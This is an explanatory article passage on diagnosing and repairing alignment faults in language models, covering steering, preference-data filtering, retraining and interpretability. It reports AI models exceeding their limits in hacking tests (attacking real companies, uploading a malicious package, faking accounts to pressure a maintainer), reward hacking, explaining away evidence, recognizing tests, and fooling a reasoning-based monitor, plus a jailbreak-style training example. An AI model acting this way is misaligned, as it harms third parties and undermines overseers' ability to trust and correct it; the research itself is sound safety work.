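Several groups have tried to keep the intended effect of steering while reducing the rest. In May 2026, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, proposed choosing the new activation x by minimizing

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the old activation. Σ comes from activations on ordinary text and makes a change expensive along directions in which the activations are usually large. The method also fixes how closely x points along the concept's direction, and keeps the activation's length the same.

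This example leaves out the length condition for simplicity. Suppose an engineer wants to lower the flattery reading along (0.6, 0.8) by 4, and the penalty for a unit change in the second number is 16 times the penalty for one in the first. The ordinary push, (−2.4, −3.2), has a penalty of 2.4² + 16 × 3.2², or about 170. The push (−6, −0.5) also lowers the reading by 4, but its penalty is only 40.

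The push with fewer side effects hardly changes the second number, so it may also reduce the flattery less, like the probe directions Sadeghi and Becker tested.

In tests on four models, the method was up to 20% more accurate on general tasks than plain addition at the same steering success. Most of that gain seems to come from preserving the activation's length. A simpler method that only rotates the activation toward the concept did nearly as well. Its average accuracy was within about 0.3 percentage points, and its average steering success was within about 2 points. The team tested for side effects only on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, abilities that steering tends not to affect.

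Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, instead changed the layer being steered, replacing its feed-forward part with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce a layer's computation rather than its input. They trained it toward three goals at once: steering should produce the target behavior, the steered model should respond to harmful requests as the original would, and the unsteered model should stay as it was.

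The team then steered toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. Under one steering method, the ordinary Gemma 3 4B complied with 42% of harmful requests from datasets that the team had not used in training, and the version with the transcoder complied with 14%. In Gemma 3 12B, the rate fell from 35% to 13%. These are large improvements, but they are for a single target behavior, and the training protects only the behaviors that someone listed. An engineer who listed only harmful requests would have no particular reason to expect protection for, say, honesty or political neutrality.

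Steering only when a detector finds the fault confines the side effects to fewer conversations. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain the fault, and a detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the others. It would trigger steering in 95 + 198 = 293 conversations. About two-thirds of those don't contain the fault, but the remaining 9,707 conversations aren't steered at all.

Siu and colleagues found that conditional steering usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects. It worked poorly for bias, probably because prompts about bias resemble ordinary prompts and triggered the steering too often. In Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased and more willing to comply with harmful requests. A detector that reads activations may also miss disguised harmful requests, as the over-refusal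 fix does, because those requests look harmless in the activations.

### Wrong diagnosis or blunt tool

Side effects alone are weak evidence that an engineer has named the wrong concept. Steering along a random direction can damage refusals even though no diagnosis was involved, so a well-chosen direction may do the same damage just by disturbing the model. The transcoder results also suggest that the steering tool causes much of the damage. Changing one layer cut harmful compliance by more than 20 percentage points in the Gemma models, with the same target behavior and the same methods of finding a direction. If the choice of target had caused most of the damage, that change should not have helped so much.

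The bias result is different. If steering leaves the stereotypes in place and suppresses something else, the direction does not control stereotyping in that model, and weaker steering along it would not help. The over-refusal result falls in between, because the direction controls both over-refusal and a safeguard.

An engineer can partly tell these cases apart by comparing side effects. Damage that also appears with random or unrelated directions of the same strength probably comes from the intervention itself. If the damage appears only with the chosen direction and persists under gentler methods, the concept probably affects more than its label suggests. The diagnosis is then incomplete, even if the concept did cause the original failure.

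A correct diagnosis can still lead to a weak fix, because side effects limit how strongly an engineer can steer the model. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) identified a direction along which steering could raise or lower bias. At strengths that preserved at least 90% of the correct answers, steering corrected only 7% to 20% of the bias-induced errors. For a model with 800 correct answers and 200 biased errors, steering would fix 14 to 40 errors but could make up to 80 correct answers wrong.

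## Do fixes to training data and weights go deeper?

A fix to the training data or the weights acts earlier in the causal chain than steering does and doesn't have to be kept switched on, but it can still miss the root cause. Researchers have sometimes removed the training examples that seemed responsible for a fault and found that most of the fault remained.

### Predicting what a dataset will teach

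The best-documented case involves Olmo 3, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes the training data and copies of the model saved between training stages, so outsiders can repeat a stage with one thing changed. One late stage is preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labeled preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 pairs. According to Ai2, this stage improved Olmo's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests.

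Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for the cause in the pairs themselves. They work at the interpretability company Goodfire, which calls the approach predictive data debugging. It forecasts what preference training will strengthen or weaken before anyone runs it:

1. They run a model that has not yet had preference training on both answers in each pair, and record which SAE latents are active.
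2. They sort the latents into groups that tend to be active together, such as latents for refusing, and sort the pairs by topic.
3. For each pair and each group, they count the latents active in the preferred answer, subtract the number active in the rejected one, and divide by the size of the group.
4. They compare the average score within a topic with the average in the rest of the dataset. This cancels out general differences, such as preferred answers being longer.

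Suppose the refusal group has 10 latents. In a typical pair about jailbreaks disguised as fiction, 1 is active in the preferred answer and 7 are active in the rejected one, so the score is −0.6. If the average elsewhere is +0.1, the difference is −0.7. Training on these pairs should then make the model refuse such requests less often.

To test the forecasts, the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its answers before and after. The forecasts explained 90% of the variance in how much the groups of latents changed. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the forecasts would work on prompts unlike those in the dataset.

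The method also identifies individual preference pairs. In one example from Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the prompt describes a fictional world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. The preferred answer plays along and the rejected one refuses.

### Removing the examples

Bhalla and colleagues then computed a refusal direction and used it to find the pairs in which the rejected answer refused much more strongly than the preferred one. They removed the top 5% and repeated the preference training. These are the average rates of harmful answers on several safety benchmarks, along with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered:

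| Model | Harmful answers before preference training | After | After, with 5% of pairs removed | Harmless requests answered, full data → 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 98.8% → 96.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 98.0% → 93.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 100% → 97.6% |
| Tulu 3 70B (own preference data) | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 97.6% → 94.0% |

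The repair kept nearly all of the gain in general ability. The table shows the best of several settings for the two smallest models, which makes the method look slightly better than it is, but the team tried only one setting for the 32B model.

The rise in Olmo 3 7B is 1.2 points, which could be chance. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that refusal rates on one benchmark differed by 5.6 points between two copies of a smaller Olmo model trained with the same recipe but different random seeds. However, the rate rose in all four models, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also found that preference training made Olmo 3 7B less safe. On one of that paper's two benchmarks, a later stage of reinforcement learning lowered the rate of unsafe answers, but it stayed higher than before preference training.

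Ai2 says Goodfire traced "part of the regression" to individual examples. Goodfire gives no figure for the rest, and one can't be calculated from the table. In three of the models, removing the pairs brought harmful answers well below the level before preference training, so the pairs would seem to explain more than 100% of the rise. The likely reason is that the dataset also contains pairs that teach refusal. If 20 pairs teach compliance and 15 teach refusal, the net push is 5 toward compliance, and removing 10 of the compliance pairs makes it 5 toward refusal. Removing pairs may therefore outweigh other causes without removing them, much as honesty steering made a misaligned model more honest than it had been originally. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, another study of Olmo 3, it is still unclear how the data causes such changes.

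In an earlier study, changing the training data more clearly left some of the misbehavior in place. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* examined Olmo 2 7B, which had learned to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 most suspicious of 378,000 preference pairs and retraining cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels on the suspicious pairs cut them by 78%, but slightly reduced math performance.

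Twenty language models wrote the answers in that dataset, and removing everything written by the worst four cut harmful answers by 84%. This suggests that the choice of those four models is a deeper cause than any single pair, and a developer can avoid that choice next time.

### When the responsible examples are not enough

Refusal turned out to be an easy case. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to repair four narrower faults that preference training had taught Llama 3.1 8B:

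| Fault | Before preference training | After | After, with the best fix | Share of the rise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up links in answers on sensitive topics | 37 | 412 | 354 | 15% |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (scale of 1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 | 44% |
| Naming the benchmark that a description comes from | 8% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
| Crude fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | 7% |

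Only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant. The team achieved it by removing 9,732 pairs with links in the preferred answer, but about 85% of the rise in made-up links remained. Goodfire interprets this to mean that the model had learned what helpfulness looks like. If so, it could also have learned this from many pairs without links.

The fan fiction is about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Removing the preference pairs containing these stories had almost no effect, and the team then found a much larger set of them in the data for an earlier training stage. The preference data had only amplified something the model had already learned, so training data can contain both proximate causes and earlier ones.

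*data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that this problem is common. The researchers trained a version of Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 example answers. They scored each example by how much it was likely to contribute to a behavior, removed the top scorers, retrained the model, and compared it with one retrained after removing examples at random. Many broad behaviors came back even when they trained only on a narrow slice of the data, such as coding examples. Their best guess is that the model already associates these behaviors with assistants, so almost any examples of an assistant at work may bring them out, and no small set of examples teaches them. Refusal was the main exception.

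This training was scaled down, so full-scale training might have different effects. But the result is consistent with Goodfire's, and it means the success with refusals is a poor guide to how filtering would affect flattery.

### Using concepts during training

Concept-level diagnosis can also change what a model learns from data that stays in the training set. One way is to steer the model toward the unwanted trait during training. Suppose a model has a flattery reading of 2, and its training data rewards answers with a reading of 7. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model's reading approaches 7. If an engineer adds 5 along the flattery direction throughout training, the activations already fit the data, so training should change the weights very little. When the engineer stops adding 5 after training, the reading should be back near 2.

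*Persona Vectors* (2025), from Anthropic's fellowship program, tested steering during and after fine-tuning on two small open models, using difference-of-means directions for evil, flattery and hallucination. Steering toward a trait during fine-tuning largely kept the models from acquiring it. Steering against the trait afterwards also reduced it, but strong steering lowered scores on general knowledge. Steering during training preserved those scores better, which makes sense because a model steered in training is no longer steered when it is used.

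Later results are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in about 5% of the training data, including a habit of mentioning goblins, which then appeared in about half of the model's answers. Steering during preference training substantially reduced such traits, but it was less reliable on the real safety problem of harmful answers. With Tulu 3 70B, they first pushed activations away from refusal on some preferred answers, hoping that training would strengthen refusal to compensate. Harmful answers fell only from 19.7% to 17.9%. When they instead pushed activations toward refusal on the rejected answers, the rate fell to 8.8%.

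The less successful version also made the models' refusal directions less effective for steering, mainly for steering toward compliance. That might make an attack harder, but it also suggests that training with steering can disturb the direction a later steering fix would depend on.

Reward shaping worked better. It leaves the activations alone and uses the concept to change how much the model learns from each pair. The usual loss in preference training is −log σ(βΔ). Δ measures how much the model has shifted toward the preferred answer since training began, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Reward shaping adds a term:

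loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s₊ − s₋))

Here s₊ and s₋ are the refusal readings of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength. At the start of training Δ is 0, and every pair normally pushes on the weights with a force proportional to 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. With λ = −2, the two kinds of pair now have very different effects:

| Pair | s₊ | s₋ | Added term | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer complies, rejected one refuses | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0.02 |
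| Preferred answer refuses, rejected one complies | 1 | −1 | −4 | 0.98 |

The model learns almost nothing from the pair that teaches compliance and nearly twice as much as usual from the pair that teaches refusal. In Olmo 3.1 32B, this cut harmful answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, and the model still answered 96.4% of harmless requests. In Olmo 3 7B, a stronger setting cut harmful answers from 13.2% to 1.4%, but it also cut answers to harmless requests from 98.0% to 80.4%. This drop in harmless answers is the same kind of displacement that steering causes, but here it is in the weights.

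Training with concepts has other side effects. When the team tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, others such as tables and emojis usually changed as well. Filters based on SAE latents were more selective, but reduced formatting less overall.

### Retraining without a diagnosis

Engineers can also repair a model without knowing what caused the fault. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an attempt to do this with AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For each of ten faults, including deception, flattery, hallucination and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

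Each method's score came from three to five benchmarks for the fault in question. For each benchmark, the researchers computed the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model's honesty score rises from 0.6 to 0.9 out of a possible 1, its share of the possible improvement is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any one of them is zero. A method that achieved 80% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 53%. This is a sensible defense against fixes that fit only one test. When the agents optimized for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

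When the agents worked with several benchmarks, their top method for each of the ten faults also beat the original model on another benchmark that they had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so the cleanest evidence comes from Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behavior over one to five turns of conversation. The chosen methods beat the original models on almost every fault and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

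Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The evidence on side effects is weaker. The researchers disqualified any method that left the new model's 95% confidence interval entirely below the old one's on general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following. If both intervals were ±3 points, a method could lose almost 6 points and pass. The check also covers only abilities that steering tends to leave intact while it damages refusals or shifts political answers, so a fix for flattery could pass and still make the model easier to jailbreak.

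In separate runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents reduced all ten faults together. So the ten goals are compatible, but a fix aimed at only one fault could still affect the other nine.

These successes also don't identify a root cause, because the training may have either undone whatever produced the deception or taught a strong new habit that masks it.

### Knowledge that is only hidden

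Unlearning is the clearest example of a change to the weights that may treat only a symptom. It is further training meant to make a model lose dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious. Afterwards the model fails questions on the subject, but its middle layers may still compute the answer if the training only trained the last layers to suppress it. A post on neurons that Anthropic published in November 2026 concludes that most of the unlearning methods it tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

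One way to test whether a fix removed knowledge or only hid it is to train the model a little further. If the knowledge returns, most of it was probably still there, since learning a subject from nothing takes much longer. This test shows whether the problem can recur, and it matters most for models with published weights, because anyone can train those further.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out from the start holds up better than adding safeguards later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information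 when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

Of the fixes with evidence behind them, filtering the training data comes about the closest to removing a root cause. It is expensive, because the developer has to train the model again from the beginning. It also works better for facts than for dispositions, such as a tendency to flatter. A developer can delete most documents about a pathogen, but flattery appears in every kind of text. Anthropic warns that even some knowledge may be hard to remove, because capabilities with both good and bad uses may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method, including filtering, can separate them cleanly.

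### Steering, data repair and retraining compared

The table shows which of the four tests drawn from hospitals have been applied to each kind of fix. The comparison is rough because the results come from different models and faults, so the sizes of the effects cannot be compared across a row. A blank means these studies supply no evidence.

| Test | Steering a finished model | Repairing the training data | Changing or adding training |
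|---|---|---|---|
| Works on new cases | Honesty steering worked in four new settings; steering against backdoors mostly failed | Worked for refusals; four narrow faults mostly remained | All ten automated fixes improved an unseen benchmark |
| Survives further training | An honesty direction still worked in two fine-tuned models | Filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the missing subject | Most unlearning methods appear only to hide knowledge |
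| Avoids failures elsewhere | A fix for over-refusal weakened resistance to disguised harmful requests in all 20 tests | Olmo 3 7B answered 93% of harmless requests, down from 98% | With reward shaping, Olmo 3 7B answered 80% of harmless requests, down from 98% |
| Beats a sham fix | Corrected 174 wrong choices, against 21 for random pushes | Removing selected examples worked for refusal, but poorly for many broad behaviors | |

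A second copy of the model, given the same amount of training on neutral data, could serve as a control. Without that comparison, some of the improvement could come from further training of any kind.

Researchers could also compare the three kinds of fix more fairly. They could start from Olmo 3 after its ordinary preference training and use the same refusal direction for each fix: steering the finished model, choosing which preference pairs to remove before repeating that training, and shaping the rewards. They could adjust the fixes so that all three models answer the same share of harmless requests, then fine-tune the models on something unrelated and count the harmful answers again. They would have to leave the steering on for the steered model.

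## What have developers found when they looked for root causes in their own models?

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. It published an explanation within a week, announced fixes a month later, and then withdrew part of the explanation.

### A misconfigured test

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described what the search had found:

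- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
- An internal research model broke into another company's application, then recognized that the company was real and stopped.

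In each case, the prompt told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic concluded that the models had mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

The misconfiguration was a cause, because without it the models could not have reached these companies by the routes they used. But it was not a root cause, because correcting it would not have prevented similar failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code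 to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

### Fixes before the full diagnosis

On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed what the company had changed. Some of the changes resemble strong actions in the hospitals' action hierarchy. For example, a classifier now blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Other changes depend on the model's cooperation. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the new wording still applies if someone leaves the connection open.

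The August post also named two faults in the models themselves, motivated reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic suspected that both came partly from reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores in training without doing the task properly. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed such cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other organizations' systems, while the production models did nothing as severe. Flawed training can therefore produce this kind of behavior, but the experiment doesn't show how much of Mythos 5's behavior came from such training.

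### Testing what the model believed

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 9, 2026) added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. It also withdrew the claim that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. That claim was based on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation.

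The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize evidence that the systems were real. They showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion after only about 1% of its actions.

This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the model in the incident had a reason for doubt that the copies lacked. Suppose a model is 95% sure that its network is simulated, and each genuine-looking result is five times as likely on the real internet as on a simulated one. It should put the chance that the network is real at only about 21% after one such result, but at about 87% after three independent ones. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never systematically tested whether the network was real.

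The investigators then asked the model, at many points in the record, whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it decided to upload the package, it said they might in about 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero. When the investigators described the question as a private note, acknowledgment of possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled down its actions only 7% of the time.

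In the most informative test, the investigators added signs that the network was real just before the model committed to the upload, then reran it from that point. The model wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it acted outside the test environment just as often, in about 45% of reruns. Because weakening the model's false belief that the network wasn't real did not reduce the behavior, that belief can't fully explain the attack. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. The results are consistent with the model giving little weight to whether the network was real unless the answer was beyond doubt.

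Similar edits had different effects on the three models:

| Model | Little or no effect | Stopped the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs of a real network | A line stating that the host was live on the public internet (no uploads by the original route) |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old (action against it went from 69% to 67%) | A note prohibiting access (69% to 0%) |
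| Internal research model | A real company's name (it stopped in 5.5% of reruns) | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real (it stopped in 100%) |

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real but assumed it had permission. A fix that made models better at recognizing the real internet might have helped the research model but would not have helped Opus 4.7, even though the same misconfiguration contributed to both incidents.

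The models' inability to quit also contributed. When the investigators gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun that started from the point where its target shut down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so.

### How often it happened again

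The research model's decision to stop looked encouraging in July, when Anthropic noted that only its newest model had backed off. But when Anthropic reran the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, which suggests that the original decision was partly luck. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, as Anthropic thinks possible, it might never stop.

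To see how other models would behave from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated hacking test that they could not solve without going out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had even lower rates, 21% and 22%, perhaps partly because they were less capable. The test was designed to provoke misbehavior, so these rates do not predict how often it would happen in ordinary use.

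In all the harmful runs, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, which is correct in a simulation. The newer models' lower rates could mean that training improved them, or that they behave better when they suspect a test. According to XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

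AISI's investigation weakens the idea that believing it was in a simulation excuses Mythos 5's behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

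In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported similar cases outside these incidents. For example, Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe.

### The search through training

In September, Anthropic also tried to find out where the biased reasoning had come from. It could not identify a single root cause.

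Anthropic first measured biased reasoning across its models, using 12 scenarios scored from 1 (best) to 10. Most of the older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 less than 2. Anthropic tentatively credits the overall decline to changes in its training environments.

But these scores also suggest that biased reasoning was not the main reason Mythos 5 stood out. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5, yet took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often in the simulated hacking test. Something else, such as greater recklessness or skill, must account for much of the difference.

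The investigators next looked for biased reasoning in the training records. A classifier flagged mild forms of it in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. Since the rate did not rise, Anthropic concludes that training probably did not reward the habit directly. The most common mild form was arguing that a shortcut was acceptable because the tests would not check for it, and it is unclear how closely these forms are related to what happened in the incident.

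Anthropic also suggests that models may have learned to assume a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so many of their training tasks are simulations. In one group of computer tasks, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts this way in 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. Opus 5's late rate was higher, at 0.21%, yet it behaved much better in the hacking test, so this habit can't be the whole explanation either.

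The strongest evidence comes from a retraining experiment. Anthropic developed environments that reward a model for accepting failure when a task is impossible, and trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that leaving the environments out was a mistake.

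In the later experiment, the investigators took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning, with an average bias score of about 5.2, and trained it with more of these environments. Its score fell to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But the halfway copy was already more biased than the released model, so the missing environments explain why the bias remained but not how it arose.

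NASA's method requires asking why once more, and the answer is that the company chose the more usable model based on tests too weak to reveal the drawbacks of that choice. This is closer to a root cause than "biased reasoning" is, because it could produce other faults in later models. It can't be the only cause, since models from other companies behaved similarly in AISI's tests.

### A convenient first answer

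Anthropic's July account followed the hospital reformers' advice to look beyond the individual who made the mistake, in this case the model. It cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and attributed the mistake mainly to a cause outside the model.

The advice makes less sense for a model. A hospital cannot redesign its surgeons, and another surgeon may never make the same mistake. But Anthropic trained Mythos 5, and every copy has the same weights, so a tendency to explain away evidence is as much a fault in the system as an open network connection. The configuration error was also a convenient cause, like those hospital investigators settle for under time pressure, because Anthropic could fix it without retraining anything.

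Unlike many hospitals, Anthropic reopened its own investigation within six weeks. It also arranged for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and employees.

Like the first account, automated monitors can go wrong by relying on what the model wrote. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning along with its actions. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning.

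### Translating activations into English

If a model's own account is unreliable, its activations might provide a better one. Anthropic examined them with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in May.

An NLA works much like an SAE, but its middle step is a paragraph of English instead of a list of latents. It consists of two modified copies of the model. The first writes a description of an activation h, and the second uses only that description to produce an approximation of the activation, ĥ. Training rewards descriptions that make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 10 and the NLA's error is 3, the NLA explains 70% of the variance. The NLAs in the paper explain 60% to 80%.

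The training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable. The researchers first taught both copies to work with summaries written by Claude, because some early versions without this step produced garbled text. The descriptions still contain many false details. For example, an NLA may name a king when the text is about his dynasty but never mentions him. The researchers therefore rely more on general themes and on claims that recur across neighboring tokens.

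Anthropic's researchers used NLAs in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the word didn't seem to cause the switch to Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's "real" native language.

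This made the researchers wonder whether someone had translated foreign prompts in the training data into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. A concept-level reading thus led to a likely cause in training, as Goodfire's analysis of preference data did for Olmo. The match is strong evidence, but only retraining without those examples would prove that they caused the switching.

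In a second case, concerning honesty, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the calculator. References to deception appeared only as the model wrote the answer, which the researchers take as a sign that it noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. To check whether the model had relied on its own earlier answer, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly SAE latents affect an output. A latent for "ends in 91" was active before the model used the calculator, and it outweighed the one for "ends in 92".

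Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also had AI agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its scoring system. Agents with an NLA could identify this root cause without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could search all the training data. The extra data led agents to search the later stages of training, where they expected misbehavior to start, but the revealing documents were in the pretraining data.

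NLAs were less decisive in the Mythos 5 incident. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its environment simulated, the NLA description indicated that the environment was real. The NLA also described some of the model's answers to the investigators as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the phrase may only describe the text. Anthropic considers the results inconclusive and says it still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more than its interpretability tools. This is a little surprising after the July mistake, but researchers have much more practice judging what a model writes than judging NLA descriptions.

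### What the laboratories now want from interpretability

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that finding the root causes of unwanted behavior is now one of the main aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team's main goal used to be a complete account of how models work. Lindsey gives the recent incidents as one reason for the change, since investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves investigators with less to read.

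Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also given up on complete explanations but drew a different lesson. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) argues that partial understanding is often enough, and that researchers should choose a concrete problem, try the simplest methods first and measure whether they work.

Nanda and colleagues' main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misbehavior on existing safety tests because it often recognized that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, misbehavior rose to about 8%. They used this steering to diagnose the problem rather than repair it. It showed them that the perfect score was misleading, even without knowing why the model had become so good at recognizing tests. However, some of the 8% may be a side effect, as Nanda and colleagues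 acknowledge, because even random steering can make models comply with harmful requests.

The two approaches are compatible if a proposed root cause has to pass a practical test. DeepMind's team treats correctly predicting what will change a model's behavior as good evidence of understanding, and a claim about a root cause implies such a prediction. If mistranslated examples caused Opus 4.6's Russian answers, retraining without those examples should stop them. If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it had not learned to accept failure, a version that has learned this should stop at the boundary even in a kind of task it wasn't trained on.
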